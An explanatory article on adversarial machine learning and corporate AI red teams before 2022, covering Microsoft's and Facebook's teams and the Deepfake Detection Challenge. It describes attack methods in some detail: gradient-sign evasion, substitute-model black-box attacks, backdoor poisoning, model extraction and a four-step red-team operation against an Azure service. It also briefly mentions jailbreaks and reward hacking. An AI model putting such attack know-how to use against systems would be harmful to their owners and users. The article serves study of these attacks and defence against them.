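# Security red teams and threat matrices for machine learning before 2022

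## Attacks on models and capabilities of models

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. For most of its history it was an academic subject. Between 2018 and 2021, a few companies and public bodies, including Microsoft, Facebook and the US Department of Defense, began to attack their own models as a hostile outsider would. Security researchers also began to list the known attacks in tables patterned on ATT&CK, the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of how attackers behave in ordinary computer networks. Typical targets in this period were email filters and malware detectors. Both are classifiers, and the attacks are easiest to understand on a classifier.

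### What a classifier is

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or legitimate mail, malware or harmless file, stop sign or speed limit sign. During training, a learning algorithm goes through many correctly labelled examples and adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model's answers mostly match the labels, so nobody writes the rules by hand. The trained model then classifies unlabelled inputs. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, uses the stop sign as an example. The algorithm picks up patterns of pixels, such as large areas of red and the shapes of the four letters, and the trained model recognises stop signs only by searching new images for those patterns.

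The simplest kind of classifier is a linear classifier. It represents each input as a list of numbers called features (for an email, perhaps how often each of 100 words occurs), multiplies each feature by a weight, and compares the sum, called the score, with a threshold.

### The main attacks

In an evasion attack, someone changes an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. For instance, a spammer pads a message with words that are common in legitimate mail until the filter lets it through. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and it can be a physical object. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that mislead road-sign detectors.

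Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns. For example, spam stuffed with long runs of ordinary words, once it is in the training set, teaches a filter to block legitimate mail. In a backdoor attack, a more selective form of poisoning, the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and relabels them, and the trained model then puts any image with that patch into the category the attacker chose. Poisoning requires some influence over the training process, which outsiders seldom have unless the system keeps learning from its users. The real cases that Vassilev and colleagues cite include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in less than a day in 2016, and the millions of emails that attackers sent to Gmail to mistrain its spam filter.

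Model extraction, also called model stealing, means building a copy of a model from its outputs on many queries. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) demonstrated it against BigML and Amazon, two companies that sold predictions from models on their own servers. One of its methods works on logistic regression, a common type of linear model. Many services return a confidence value along with the label, and a fixed formula converts that value back into the model's score. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with 100 weights and a threshold has 101 unknowns, so 101 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them. The attacker no longer has to pay for predictions and, more importantly for security, gains a private copy on which to test ways to evade the original.

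Two further attacks target the training data. In one, model inversion, an attacker recovers information about that data from the model's outputs. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, reconstructed recognisable pictures of people's faces from a name and access to the model. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the attack produces a typical member of a category, not a stored photograph. Where each category is one person, this distinction does little to protect that person's privacy.

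Membership inference is a narrower attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. An attacker who has a patient's record and can query a model trained on hospital discharges may find out that the patient was in hospital. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) did this by training a second model to recognise how the target's predictions differ between records it was trained on and records it was not. Models that they trained on Google's and Amazon's services were vulnerable.

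### Evasion in numbers

Evasion has a compact formal statement. Let f(x) be the category that a model assigns to an input x, where x is a list of numbers. The attacker looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with no feature changed by more than e.

The limit e keeps the change small, for example too small for anyone to notice in a photograph. Without such a limit, the problem is trivial, because the attacker could simply replace the spam with a harmless message.

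For example, a linear spam filter might have 100 features, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and block any email that scores above zero. An attacker has a spam email that scores 0.3, so the filter blocks it, but she can change each feature by up to 0.05. She lowers the features with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Each change reduces the score by only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, but all 100 together reduce it by 0.5. The email now scores −0.2 and gets through.

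*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general formula. If an attacker can change each feature by e, the score shifts by e times the average size of the weights times the number of features. With the same limit per feature, the filter's score would therefore shift by 0.5 with 100 features and by 50 with 10,000. Random noise has far less effect because the changes mostly cancel. If each of the 100 changes had a random direction, the typical shift would be about 0.05, a tenth of what the attacker achieves. A filter can therefore be reliable on noisy everyday input and still fail under a deliberate change of the same size.

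Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, the error rate rose to 99 per cent. The original images are almost pure black and white, so people can still read the altered ones without difficulty.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed the fast gradient sign method for attacking neural networks. The method uses the gradient of the model's error to find whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase that error, then changes every pixel by the same amount, e, in that direction. One network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the digits altered this way. The paper argued that the attack works because neural networks behave almost linearly, so many tiny changes add up to a large effect. *Computing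 Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the central assumption of this explanation and cast doubt on it. An ordinary image and its altered version did not lie in the same linear region of the network, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The attack works on both linear models and deep networks, but adding up the small changes gives the exact effect only for linear models and is just an aid to intuition for deep networks.

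Real inputs such as emails and programs are also harder to alter mathematically than images of digits, because a word is either in an email or not, and a malicious program has to keep working after the attacker changes it. Criminals may not use mathematical methods at all. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had flagged as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which doesn't require an optimisation algorithm.

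### What the attacker knows, and what a red team does

The attacker in the example had to know the filter's weights to choose the direction of each move. Outsiders usually have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs to a model and see its outputs but not its internals. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attack that needs only this access. The attacker sends inputs to the target model, records the outputs, and trains a substitute model on the pairs. The attacker then uses the substitute to create adversarial examples and sends those to the target. They often work there too, because different models tend to err on the same altered inputs. After 800 queries, the attack succeeded 96.19 per cent of the time against a model on Amazon's service and 88.94 per cent of the time against one on Google's.

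The term "black-box" can mislead, though. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) object that no attacker starts with zero knowledge. The attacker knows what the model is for and has to know roughly which features it uses. For example, padding a malicious program with code that never runs won't evade a detector that watches what programs do when they run.

Security practitioners begin with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, with what access and means, and for what purpose. A red team then plays that attacker against its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. Biggio and Roli recommend a similar cycle to designers of learning systems: identify the threats, simulate the attacks, develop countermeasures where needed, and repeat the process before deploying the system. A security red team can also look beyond the mathematics of the model, because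 machine-learning systems run on ordinary computers. An attacker may find it easier to break into an unprotected server that holds training data than to send the model many carefully chosen queries.

### Why a patch is seldom enough

When a red team finds an ordinary software bug, a programmer can fix it by rewriting the faulty lines. The linear filter can't be fixed this way because its code works as intended, and the weights that let the attacker through are the same weights that catch spam. In the Belfer Center paper, Comiter writes that such attacks "are not bugs in code that can be fixed". Comiter also argues that the training data is finite, while an attacker can invent an unlimited number of alterations.

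Training a model on adversarial examples makes it more resistant to them but does not fully protect it. When Goodfellow and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training data, their network's error rate on such examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, but its average confidence in the remaining errors was 81.4 per cent. These figures are for the attack method the network was trained to resist, and attackers can use other methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that got past 13 published defences and another that got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues say that designing models that resist evasion and stay accurate is still an open problem.

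Comiter's verdict on evasion and poisoning would be too strong for attacks on privacy. Fredrikson and colleagues found that a service could block their kind of model inversion with almost no loss of usefulness, for instance by rounding the confidence values it gives out. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a single record, restrains membership inference but usually reduces accuracy. Even in 2022, it was unsettled how much of this fits into companies' existing routines for software flaws. The question was one of the topics at a July 2022 expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford programme, according to the workshop report from CSET (2023).

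### The academic field, 2004 to 2018

Biggio and Roli date research on attacks against machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, soon followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could trick a linear filter and leave the message readable. Many papers date the field to 2014, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception. In that year, work by Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention by showing that imperceptible changes to an image could fool deep neural networks. Vassilev and colleagues trace early evasion to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues sorted the attacks into those on training and those on the finished model, and the machine-learning conference NIPS held a first workshop in 2007. Poisoning attacks appeared in the same years, against a system that generated signatures of computer worms in 2006 and against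 a spam filter in 2008, so security products were among the field's first targets. In 2013 Szegedy's group and Biggio's independently found how to compute adversarial examples with gradients, and work on extraction, substitute models and membership inference came in 2016. By the end of 2017 Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers in two years.

### Security tests and capability evaluations

All of these attacks target the model, and they succeed when it gives a wrong label or leaks information it should have kept private. Security testers also treat the model as a target and try to find out how it fails under attack. In a capability evaluation, testers treat the model as a tool someone might use, or as an actor in its own right, and try to find out what it can do at its best.

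A spam filter can only output "spam" or "not spam", so its accuracy figures describe nearly everything it can do. Capabilities are a larger question for general-purpose models, which write programs and hold conversations, and whose developers do not know in advance everything they can do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed evaluations for "dangerous capabilities" such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, manipulating people, helping to build weapons, and spreading to other computers without human help. It deliberately left out harm from models that perform important tasks incompetently, which would include a car misreading a stop sign, on the grounds that existing tests of accuracy and robustness fit that problem best.

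Attack tests and capability tests both bear on the safeguards of a language model, the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help. Shevlane and colleagues list resistance to malicious users among the things to evaluate, but they put it under alignment (whether a model is inclined to apply its capabilities harmfully) rather than under capabilities. A tester who finds a jailbreak, an input that makes the model ignore its safeguards, has shown that a safeguard fails, but not whether the instructions the model then gives, such as a laboratory protocol, would work. To find that out, someone has to check the instructions or measure how much they help people who try to use them. A capability evaluator assumes that the safeguards can fail. Shevlane and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme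 harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, however well its safeguards have held so far.

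## Microsoft's AI Red Team, 2018 to 2021

Microsoft now dates its AI Red Team to 2018. Statements by the team's members between 2019 and 2021 suggest a slower start, with one or two specialists in adversarial machine learning starting to work with hackers who already tested the company's cloud service, Azure.

### When the team began

Microsoft's AI Red Team dates from 2018, according to two later accounts. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it had set up the team in 2018 as a group of experts from several disciplines. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led the effort, writes in an SC Media column, *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, that he founded the team in 2018 and that it was the industry's first red team focused on AI.

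In February 2020 he had put it differently. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) credited Facebook with the first AI red team in industry and called the practice unexplored by everyone else. The sentence is weak evidence about Facebook, since it cites only a paper about a dataset of deepfake videos. It is stronger evidence about Microsoft, because all eight authors worked there and were in a good position to know whether the company had such a team.

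Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) described a group called Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning, which checked the security of important models and worked with product teams, but didn't call it a red team. In May 2021, Microsoft's post announcing Counterfit, a tool for automated attacks on models, referred to "our AI red team operations".

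Hyrum Anderson led the group together with Siva Kumar. In June 2021 he told Security Unlocked, a podcast from Microsoft (2021), that he had joined about a year and a half earlier, which would be around the end of 2019. By then, Siva Kumar had championed the effort inside the company for several years. Anderson said of his first months, "I was the red team". He described an early operation as a machine-learning person "going for a ride with the Azure red team", the established group that broke into Microsoft's cloud to test it. Will Pearce, who came from ordinary network hacking and later led the AI red team, joined after Anderson. In Microsoft's *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*, a June 2021 episode, he said he had been at the company for about nine months.

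These accounts are consistent if Siva Kumar's effort began in 2018 and a team whose regular job was to attack models formed between late 2019 and late 2020. Some work was certainly under way before Anderson arrived, since Microsoft (2019) announced a paper on the security engineering problems specific to AI in February 2019. It's also possible that a red team existed in 2018 and that the 2020 paper left it out deliberately because the company preferred not to mention it. But the paper could have left it out without naming someone else as the first, and Anderson remembers having been the whole red team, which also counts against this reading.

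There are other reasons not to rely on the later accounts. The 2023 post dates the public release of Counterfit to 2020, though Microsoft released it in May 2021. Later sources also apply the team's name to work originally credited to other teams. The first published account of an attack on an Azure service credits the Azure Red Team and the Azure Trustworthy ML team, but the entry for the same operation in AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, credits "the Microsoft AI Red Team". The only source for the claim that the team was the first in the industry is Siva Kumar's later statement, and his own paper contradicts it.

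### What the team attacked

Anderson divided the risks of machine learning into three kinds. A system can be inaccurate, as when a translation service fails on some languages. It can be unfair, as when a face detector works better for some people than for others. Or someone can attack it to make it fail and harm the business. Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning took on the attacks and worked with other parts of Microsoft on the other two. Half of the group attacked Microsoft's systems, and the other half turned the lessons into defensive tools.

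The red team began an exercise by asking the people who had built the product what their worst nightmare would be, since they knew this best. It then tried to make that happen, explained how it had done so, and recommended fixes. The builders' answer served as a threat model in the sense of the previous section, with the harm chosen first and the method left open. According to Siva Kumar's column, the team's mandate was to make AI systems fail by any means necessary.

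Pearce described an exercise on expense fraud in which an employee could turn a claim for 20 dollars into one for 30 by changing a digit on the receipt. Many systems that process such claims send a document to a human only when the model's confidence falls below some level, such as 90 per cent, so a mistake the model makes confidently reaches no human reviewer. He also mentioned that the team had pushed language models into producing racist or rude text. This kind of failure differs from a wrong label and is closer to what red teams would test for in chatbots a few years later.

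Pearce thought most of the job was ordinary red teaming against the servers that held the models. The additional skill was knowing how to alter an input to get a chosen output. He relied on colleagues who were experienced data scientists for the finer points of the algorithms.

Every exercise the group published in these years involved an attacker, but the group was also aware of failures without one. In Microsoft's *Unpacking the New ML Threat Matrix* (2021), an interview about the threat matrix that Microsoft had just published with MITRE, Siva Kumar called these "unintentional failure modes" and an entirely separate world, and said that Anderson and Pearce were looking into them.

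### The survey of 28 organisations

The February 2020 paper that credited Facebook was mainly a survey. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected their machine-learning systems. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees and ten were small or medium-sized. Cybersecurity firms were the largest group, with ten, followed by five healthcare organisations and four government bodies. Most had their headquarters or operations in the United States or Europe, and none were startups.

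At each organisation, the interviewers spoke to the developer in charge of building the models and the person responsible for the security of the infrastructure. The two sometimes worked on the same team and sometimes on different ones, and in some organisations one person filled both roles. Siva Kumar and colleagues don't explain how two interviewees arrived at one answer.

All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and said of attacks on models, "This [adversarial ML] looks futuristic". Many analysts assumed that well-known machine learning libraries, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, had built-in protection because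 large companies had released them. Ten organisations rented their machine learning from a cloud provider, and one respondent expected the provider to handle robustness.

The interviewers then went through a list of eleven attacks and asked each respondent to pick the one that would hurt their organisation most.

| Attack | Answers |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
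| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples (evasion) | 2 |
| Reprogramming the model | 0 |
| Adversarial examples in the physical world | 0 |
| Malicious provider that recovers training data | 0 |
| Attack on the machine-learning supply chain | 0 |
| Exploiting flaws in software dependencies | 0 |

Poisoning and backdoors, the two attacks that corrupt training, account for 14 of the answers. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that the fame of the Tay chatbot explains some of this, and one financial technology company cited Tay in explaining its choice. Inversion and membership inference, the attacks on privacy, got seven answers together. Evasion got two, although it had made the academic field famous. Attacks that got no answers may still matter, because respondents who worried about several could choose only one, and hardly any of these organisations had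 cars, drones or other physical products that someone could attack with a sticker.

The table above has 29 answers from only 28 organisations. The paper's table of organisation types also adds up to 29, because it lists 23 organisations in security-sensitive fields where the text has 22. Perhaps the researchers counted one organisation twice or left a 29th out of some of the tables, but this is a guess.

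The paper is also inconsistent about its headline result. In the summary, 25 of the 28 organisations lack the right tools to secure their systems. In the findings, the figure is 22 of 25, because three government organisations did not give a satisfactory answer, and the accompanying table lists 22 that did not secure their systems and three that did. The most likely explanation is that someone added the three abstentions to the 22. If so, the share that reported a lack is 88 per cent of those who answered, or 79 per cent of the whole sample, not 89 per cent. The difference hardly affects the conclusion that most were unprepared, but Microsoft repeated "25 out of 28" in its posts of October 2020 and May 2021, and the announcement of its podcast, *Security Unlocked*, gave the figure as 89 per cent.

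A bigger limit of the survey is that Siva Kumar and colleagues asked only about failures caused by a malicious attacker. They deliberately excluded reward hacking (when a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted), distributional shift (when the world stops resembling the training data) and ordinary corruption of inputs, such as blur in a photograph. None of the eleven attacks concerned what a person could do with a model that worked as intended. The closest was reprogramming, in which an attacker makes a model perform a task its owner never intended, and no respondent chose it. This scope was reasonable in 2020 for organisations that mostly ran models built for one purpose, but it means we can't tell from the survey whether anybody was worried about capabilities.

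### Later surveys, and what attackers were really doing

Two years later, a larger study, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), anonymously surveyed 139 practitioners in at least 26 countries. The questionnaire asked about the most pressing security challenges in their daily work before it mentioned any particular attack. Respondents named poisoning seven times, evasion three times and model stealing once, so poisoning was again the attack on models that came to mind most readily. But they named data security and ordinary computer security far more often than all three attacks together.

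Grosse and colleagues also asked participants what had happened in practice, which the Microsoft interviewers had not reported. Twenty-four participants (17.3 per cent) had seen someone get around an AI system. Grosse and colleagues classified only five of the 24 cases as attacks on machine learning, three of them evasion and two poisoning. The rest were data breaches, ordinary intrusions or too vague to classify. Two of the evasion cases were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the most detailed poisoning case, workers who labelled training data for a partner company stalled or sabotaged the labelling because they feared that automation would replace them.

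People who thought an attack was irrelevant often had good reasons, such as that nobody outside the organisation could access its training data. Reported concern is also an imprecise measure. As a check, Grosse and colleagues included an invented threat, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Participants rated it well below the real attacks on average, but some still said they were highly concerned about it. This is a reason to treat the ranking in the Microsoft survey as a record of what people had heard about rather than an estimate of risk.

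The smaller studies mostly agree that awareness was low. Grosse and colleagues cite a study of 83 participants by Boenisch and colleagues, and 15 interviews in which Bieringer and colleagues found rudimentary attacks. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, based their study on the Microsoft survey. They found that professionals with a security background worried more about attacks on models, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. They had only 12 participants, so I wouldn't put much weight on the finding about machine learning backgrounds.

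In October 2020 Microsoft told readers that attacks on machine learning were more common than they thought, although few practitioners had met one. The company's own red team was more cautious. Anderson distinguished a risk, which exists wherever a model can be exploited, from a threat, which requires somebody who is exploiting it. He saw real threats in a few areas, such as fraud and the moderation of online content, where people keep trying variations until something gets past the filter and may not know that the filter uses a model. He had not seen the algorithmic attacks from the research literature in wide use, because guessing took less effort. Pearce said much the same and conceded that the team might be ahead of schedule, or might have "missed the mark completely". Anderson later argued the point further as a co-author of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson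 and colleagues, 2022).

Both statements can be true. Attacks on models were common if the count includes spammers rewording a message until it gets through, but rare if it includes only the mathematical attacks that the red team practised.

### The taxonomy, the threat-modelling guidance and the bug bar

Siva Kumar and colleagues compared their interview findings with the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for finding and fixing flaws while software is still in development. After the Code Red worm of 2001 exploited a one-line error in Microsoft's web server, the company stopped all new software development for two months in January 2002 to fix known security bugs. The lifecycle grew out of that effort, and every organisation in the survey knew of it. The paper lists twelve parts of the lifecycle that had no counterpart for machine learning, from secure coding rules to forensics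 after an attack.

Red teaming is one of the twelve. The argument for it is that an attack's risk depends on how much damage it would do and how likely it is. Developers can estimate the damage by threat modelling, since they know what the system is for, but an independent team has to try the attack to estimate its likelihood.

Microsoft produced three documents, each for a different audience, to fill some of these gaps. At least two date from November 2019, shortly before the survey paper, so they were not a response to it.

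Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote the taxonomy of failure modes with the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard University, for engineers and policymakers. It names the ways in which machine learning fails, and the eleven attacks in the survey come from it. Respondents were therefore choosing from a list that Microsoft had drawn up, and could not rank an attack that was missing from it. Siva Kumar later explained that the threat matrix, unlike the taxonomy, covers ordinary intrusions such as phishing and includes only techniques that Microsoft and MITRE had found to work against commercial systems. The taxonomy could include attacks that had been shown to work only in a laboratory.

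*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is guidance for developers that supplements the threat modelling Microsoft's engineers already did under the lifecycle. It is a reference for security design reviews, the meetings in which engineers look for weaknesses in a planned product. It covers both products built around AI and products that only depend on somebody else's AI service. The second group is easy to overlook, since a team that only uses a model's answers may not think of itself as doing machine learning. Marshall and colleagues open by stressing that ordinary security measures matter more than ever.

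Microsoft's bug bar was for the people who respond to incidents. A bug bar is a set of criteria for deciding how severe a reported flaw is, and therefore how fast someone has to deal with it. Ordinary software flaws get a public identification number and severity score, which let any company rank them against its other problems. A flaw in Internet Explorer in 2020, for instance, scored 7.5 out of 10. Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to score the flaws of models this way. In the meantime, Microsoft's bug bar gave its own responders, and anyone else who wanted to use it, a way to triage attacks on models.

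The guidance offered less help with fixing flaws than with ranking them. When users corrupted Tay, Microsoft took it offline. Siva Kumar and colleagues point out that this may not be possible for a model that already runs on customers' devices, and that it was unclear how anyone would check that a "patched" model no longer had the weakness and still worked as well as the old one. Anderson still called patching a "really gnarly issue" in 2021. At the end of that year, Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) added a framework for organisations to audit the security of their AI systems and track improvements.

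### The attack on an Azure service

The red team's best-known exercise of these years was an attack on an internal Azure service. The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix briefly describes it. The Azure Red Team and the Azure Trustworthy ML team jointly carried out the attack, aiming to disrupt the service.

The red team started with reconnaissance, as nearly all intruders do, but unusually, they gathered information about the machine-learning model that the service used. Anderson's podcast interview probably describes the same operation, although he didn't name it and said only that Microsoft had disclosed parts of it. The Azure hackers were skilled at searching a network but didn't know how to recognize a machine-learning model, so Anderson told them what to look for.

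Next, the team used a valid account to get the model file and the training data. This was an ordinary intrusion technique, already listed in ATT&CK, and the same login would have been just as useful for stealing a customer list. But because the team now had the original model, it did not need to train a substitute, as an attacker with only black-box access would.

Once the team had the model, it searched methodically for adversarial examples. This offline evasion attack was the step that required machine learning. It was also the step defenders were least likely to notice, because an attacker can test any number of inputs on a private copy without any of them appearing in the real service's logs.

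Finally, the team sent the examples it had found to the live service through an exposed API, the interface other programs use to send it requests. Sending requests to an exposed interface is an ordinary technique listed in ATT&CK, but these requests did damage only because of what they contained. The model misjudged them as it had in the offline tests, which helped the team disrupt the service.

One and a half of the four steps concerned the model. Microsoft made a similar point when it announced the threat matrix, saying that attackers combine phishing and other traditional techniques with attacks on the model, and that stealing a model is usually a step towards evading it. This is fairly good news for defenders. The way to stop the operation was to restrict the account that could read the model file, which security teams have known how to do for decades. It is less certain that anyone would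 have noticed the operation. Pearce complained that many machine-learning systems recorded only usage and performance and kept no logs for security purposes.

Microsoft is the only source for the published account, which omits the identity of the service, what the model decided, how a wrong decision disrupted anything, and how many of the adversarial examples worked. The account shows that such a chain of steps could succeed at one large company, where the attackers were colleagues of the defenders and had a specialist to guide them, but it can't show how hard the attack would be for an outsider.

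### The edge-device exercise

In the second Microsoft exercise on the *Case Studies Page*, the Azure Red Team tested a new product for running AI "at the edge", which means on a device near the user instead of in a data centre. Through reconnaissance, the team found that a version of the product's model was publicly available. It queried this version, studied the answers, and built an automated system that kept altering an image, in ways too small for a person to notice, until the model misread it. The same image then fooled the product. The team did not need to break in, and every step after the reconnaissance was an attack on the model.

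The login in the Azure operation and the public model in this one both gave the attackers something to practise on. If a company reuses a public model, anyone can practise on that model, and restricting accounts cannot prevent it.

Both exercises ended in evasion, which was the greatest worry in only two of the survey answers. Neither write-up mentions attempted poisoning, the attack that organisations feared most, even though the Azure team had found the training data. Perhaps the team had permission to read the data but not change it, or nobody wanted to corrupt a working service's data for a test.

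## Facebook's AI red team and the Pentagon's

Facebook uses classifiers to screen posts for nudity, hate speech and other banned content, and some users try to get past them every day. The company's red team grew out of this contest.

### From a risk-a-thon to a red team

Cristian Canton Ferrer managed Facebook teams that built detectors of objectionable and harmful content, according to his speaker biography from the RSA security conference. In 2018 he organised a three-day "risk-a-thon" in which employees competed to make the company's moderation systems fail. One team found a way to get nude images past the filter. Facebook did not consider the weakness urgent and left it unfixed, as Wired reported in July 2020.

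In February 2019 Instagram users began laying patterns such as grids or dots over their photos, which stopped the nudity filter from recognising the nudity underneath. Facebook's engineers trained the filter on images with such patterns, but this worked only briefly because users switched to other patterns. Facebook later added a second model that looks for an overlaid pattern and paints it out using the neighbouring pixels. The original filter then judges the cleaned photo.

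The first repair had the problem Comiter described, which is that users can always invent another alteration. Painting out the overlay deals with many patterns at once, but presumably not with alterations that don't look like overlays.

Facebook created its AI red team under Canton some months after the Instagram episode. The story that the risk-a-thon had predicted the attack comes from Facebook's own staff and makes the team look good. The team's existence is easier to confirm, because *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues, October 2019) lists the affiliation of its five authors, including Canton, as "AI Red Team, Facebook AI". Microsoft's researchers probably cited this paper when they credited Facebook with the industry's first AI red team, so their citation is better evidence than a paper about deepfake detection would suggest.

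### What the team attacked

The team tested moderation classifiers, misinformation detectors, and classifiers that identify political advertisements. The last two fit the focus on misinformation and election interference in Canton's biography. They also have obvious adversaries, such as advertisers who want to avoid the rules for political advertising and so have reason to word their advertisements so that the classifier misses them.

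*Abuses and misuses of AI*, Canton Ferrer's slides from 2020 or later, described the work as bringing a "loyal" adversary's mentality to AI systems, especially those already in use. The team ranked possible attacks by severity times likelihood. Severity included money, privacy, public relations and harm to people, and likelihood depended on how easily someone could discover the attack, what it would cost, and who would want to carry it out. The team then had to convince the people responsible for a system that the worst case deserved their attention. It left defences to the "blue team", the usual security term for defenders, whereas Microsoft's group also worked on defences.

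Canton showed what he called a real example, in which a classifier labelled a piece of content objectionable with 99 per cent confidence and another version of it safe with 95 per cent confidence. As with Microsoft's altered receipts, the classifier's high confidence could keep the second version from reaching human reviewers.

### How Facebook made the deepfakes

The Deepfake Detection Challenge was the team's most visible project. A deepfake here is a video in which a neural network has replaced one person's face with another's. Facebook, Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and a group of academics announced the contest in September 2019. Entrants competed for prizes totalling one million dollars by building classifiers to tell deepfakes from genuine videos.

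To build a large collection of deepfakes, Facebook hired 3,426 actors who agreed to let machine-learning models alter their faces (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020, *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*). The actors recorded themselves in ordinary rooms and outdoors, without professional lighting. The finished dataset used only 960 of them because time and computing power ran short.

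Most of the fakes came from a network with one encoder and two decoders. The encoder reduces a picture of a face to a compact description of features such as pose and lighting. Each decoder learns to rebuild one person's face from such descriptions. To make a swap, the software encodes a frame showing person A and runs the result through person B's decoder, which produces B's face in A's pose. Each pair of people needs its own model, which takes about a day to train on one graphics processor. Facebook trained 6,683 such models, pairing people who looked alike because this gave better results. It also used several other methods, some deliberately crude because many fakes in circulation are crude.

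Entrants received about 119,000 ten-second clips for training, of which 100,000 were fake. While the contest ran, a public leaderboard ranked their models on 4,000 other clips. The final ranking used 10,000 clips that no entrant had seen, half of them fake. Half of the 10,000 came from the internet, and the rest showed actors who appeared in none of the earlier sets. Facebook blurred or rotated some clips, changed their frame rate, or added distractions such as moving text and a dog mask. It also included make-up tutorials, which a detector might mistake for fakes.

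### The 65 per cent figure

By the end of March 2020, 2,114 participants had submitted 35,109 models to the Deepfake Detection Challenge. Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reported a best accuracy of 82.56 per cent on the public test. The winning model, by Selim Seferbekov, was 65.18 per cent accurate on the hidden clips. It had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and the runner-up had ranked 37th. VentureBeat led with the 82 per cent figure, whereas Fortune (2020) reported that the best algorithm was right "just 65% of the time".

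The 65.18 per cent is probably not an accuracy at all. It does not appear among the results that Dolhansky and colleagues give for the winners, and the challenge's website, where Facebook repeats the same number, calls it "average precision", which is a different measure. The contest ranked models by log loss, which also takes their confidence into account. If p is the probability that a model gives to the correct answer for a clip, then

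log loss = the average of −ln(p) over all clips.

A model that always answers "50 per cent" has a log loss of ln 2, or about 0.693, and a perfectly confident and correct model has a log loss of zero. Confident mistakes increase log loss sharply. Seferbekov's model had a log loss of 0.42798, and e to the power of −0.42798 is 0.6518. This matches the reported accuracy to four digits, which suggests that somebody at Facebook converted the log loss into a typical probability and called it accuracy.

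The two can differ widely. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 65.18 per cent on every clip would classify every clip correctly and have the same log loss as the winner. The winner may therefore have judged well over 65 per cent of the clips correctly.

The breakdown by Dolhansky and colleagues is more informative than the headline number. The last column below shows each log loss after the same conversion.

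| Clips | Winner's log loss | Typical probability for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden clips | 0.4279 | 65% |
| Clips made for the challenge | 0.1983 | 82% |
| Clips from the internet | 0.6605 | 52% |
| Answering "50 per cent" every time | 0.6931 | 50% |

On clips from the internet, the best model in the contest was hardly better by this measure than one with no information about the clips. Part of the reason may be overconfidence, since the models did better by other measures. The best area under the ROC curve among the leading models was 0.734 on these clips. This is the chance that a model rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip, and guessing gives 0.5. But when Seferbekov's model was set to catch 90 per cent of the fakes from the internet, only 54 per cent of the clips it flagged were fake.

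Researchers had claimed accuracies of up to 99 per cent for deepfake detectors, but usually on test videos that resembled the training videos, often with the same few faces and methods. For the preview paper, the red team had already tried a detector trained on FaceForensics++, a widely used academic dataset, on the actors' videos. The better of two versions caught only 27 per cent of the fakes when its thresholds were set to keep false alarms low.

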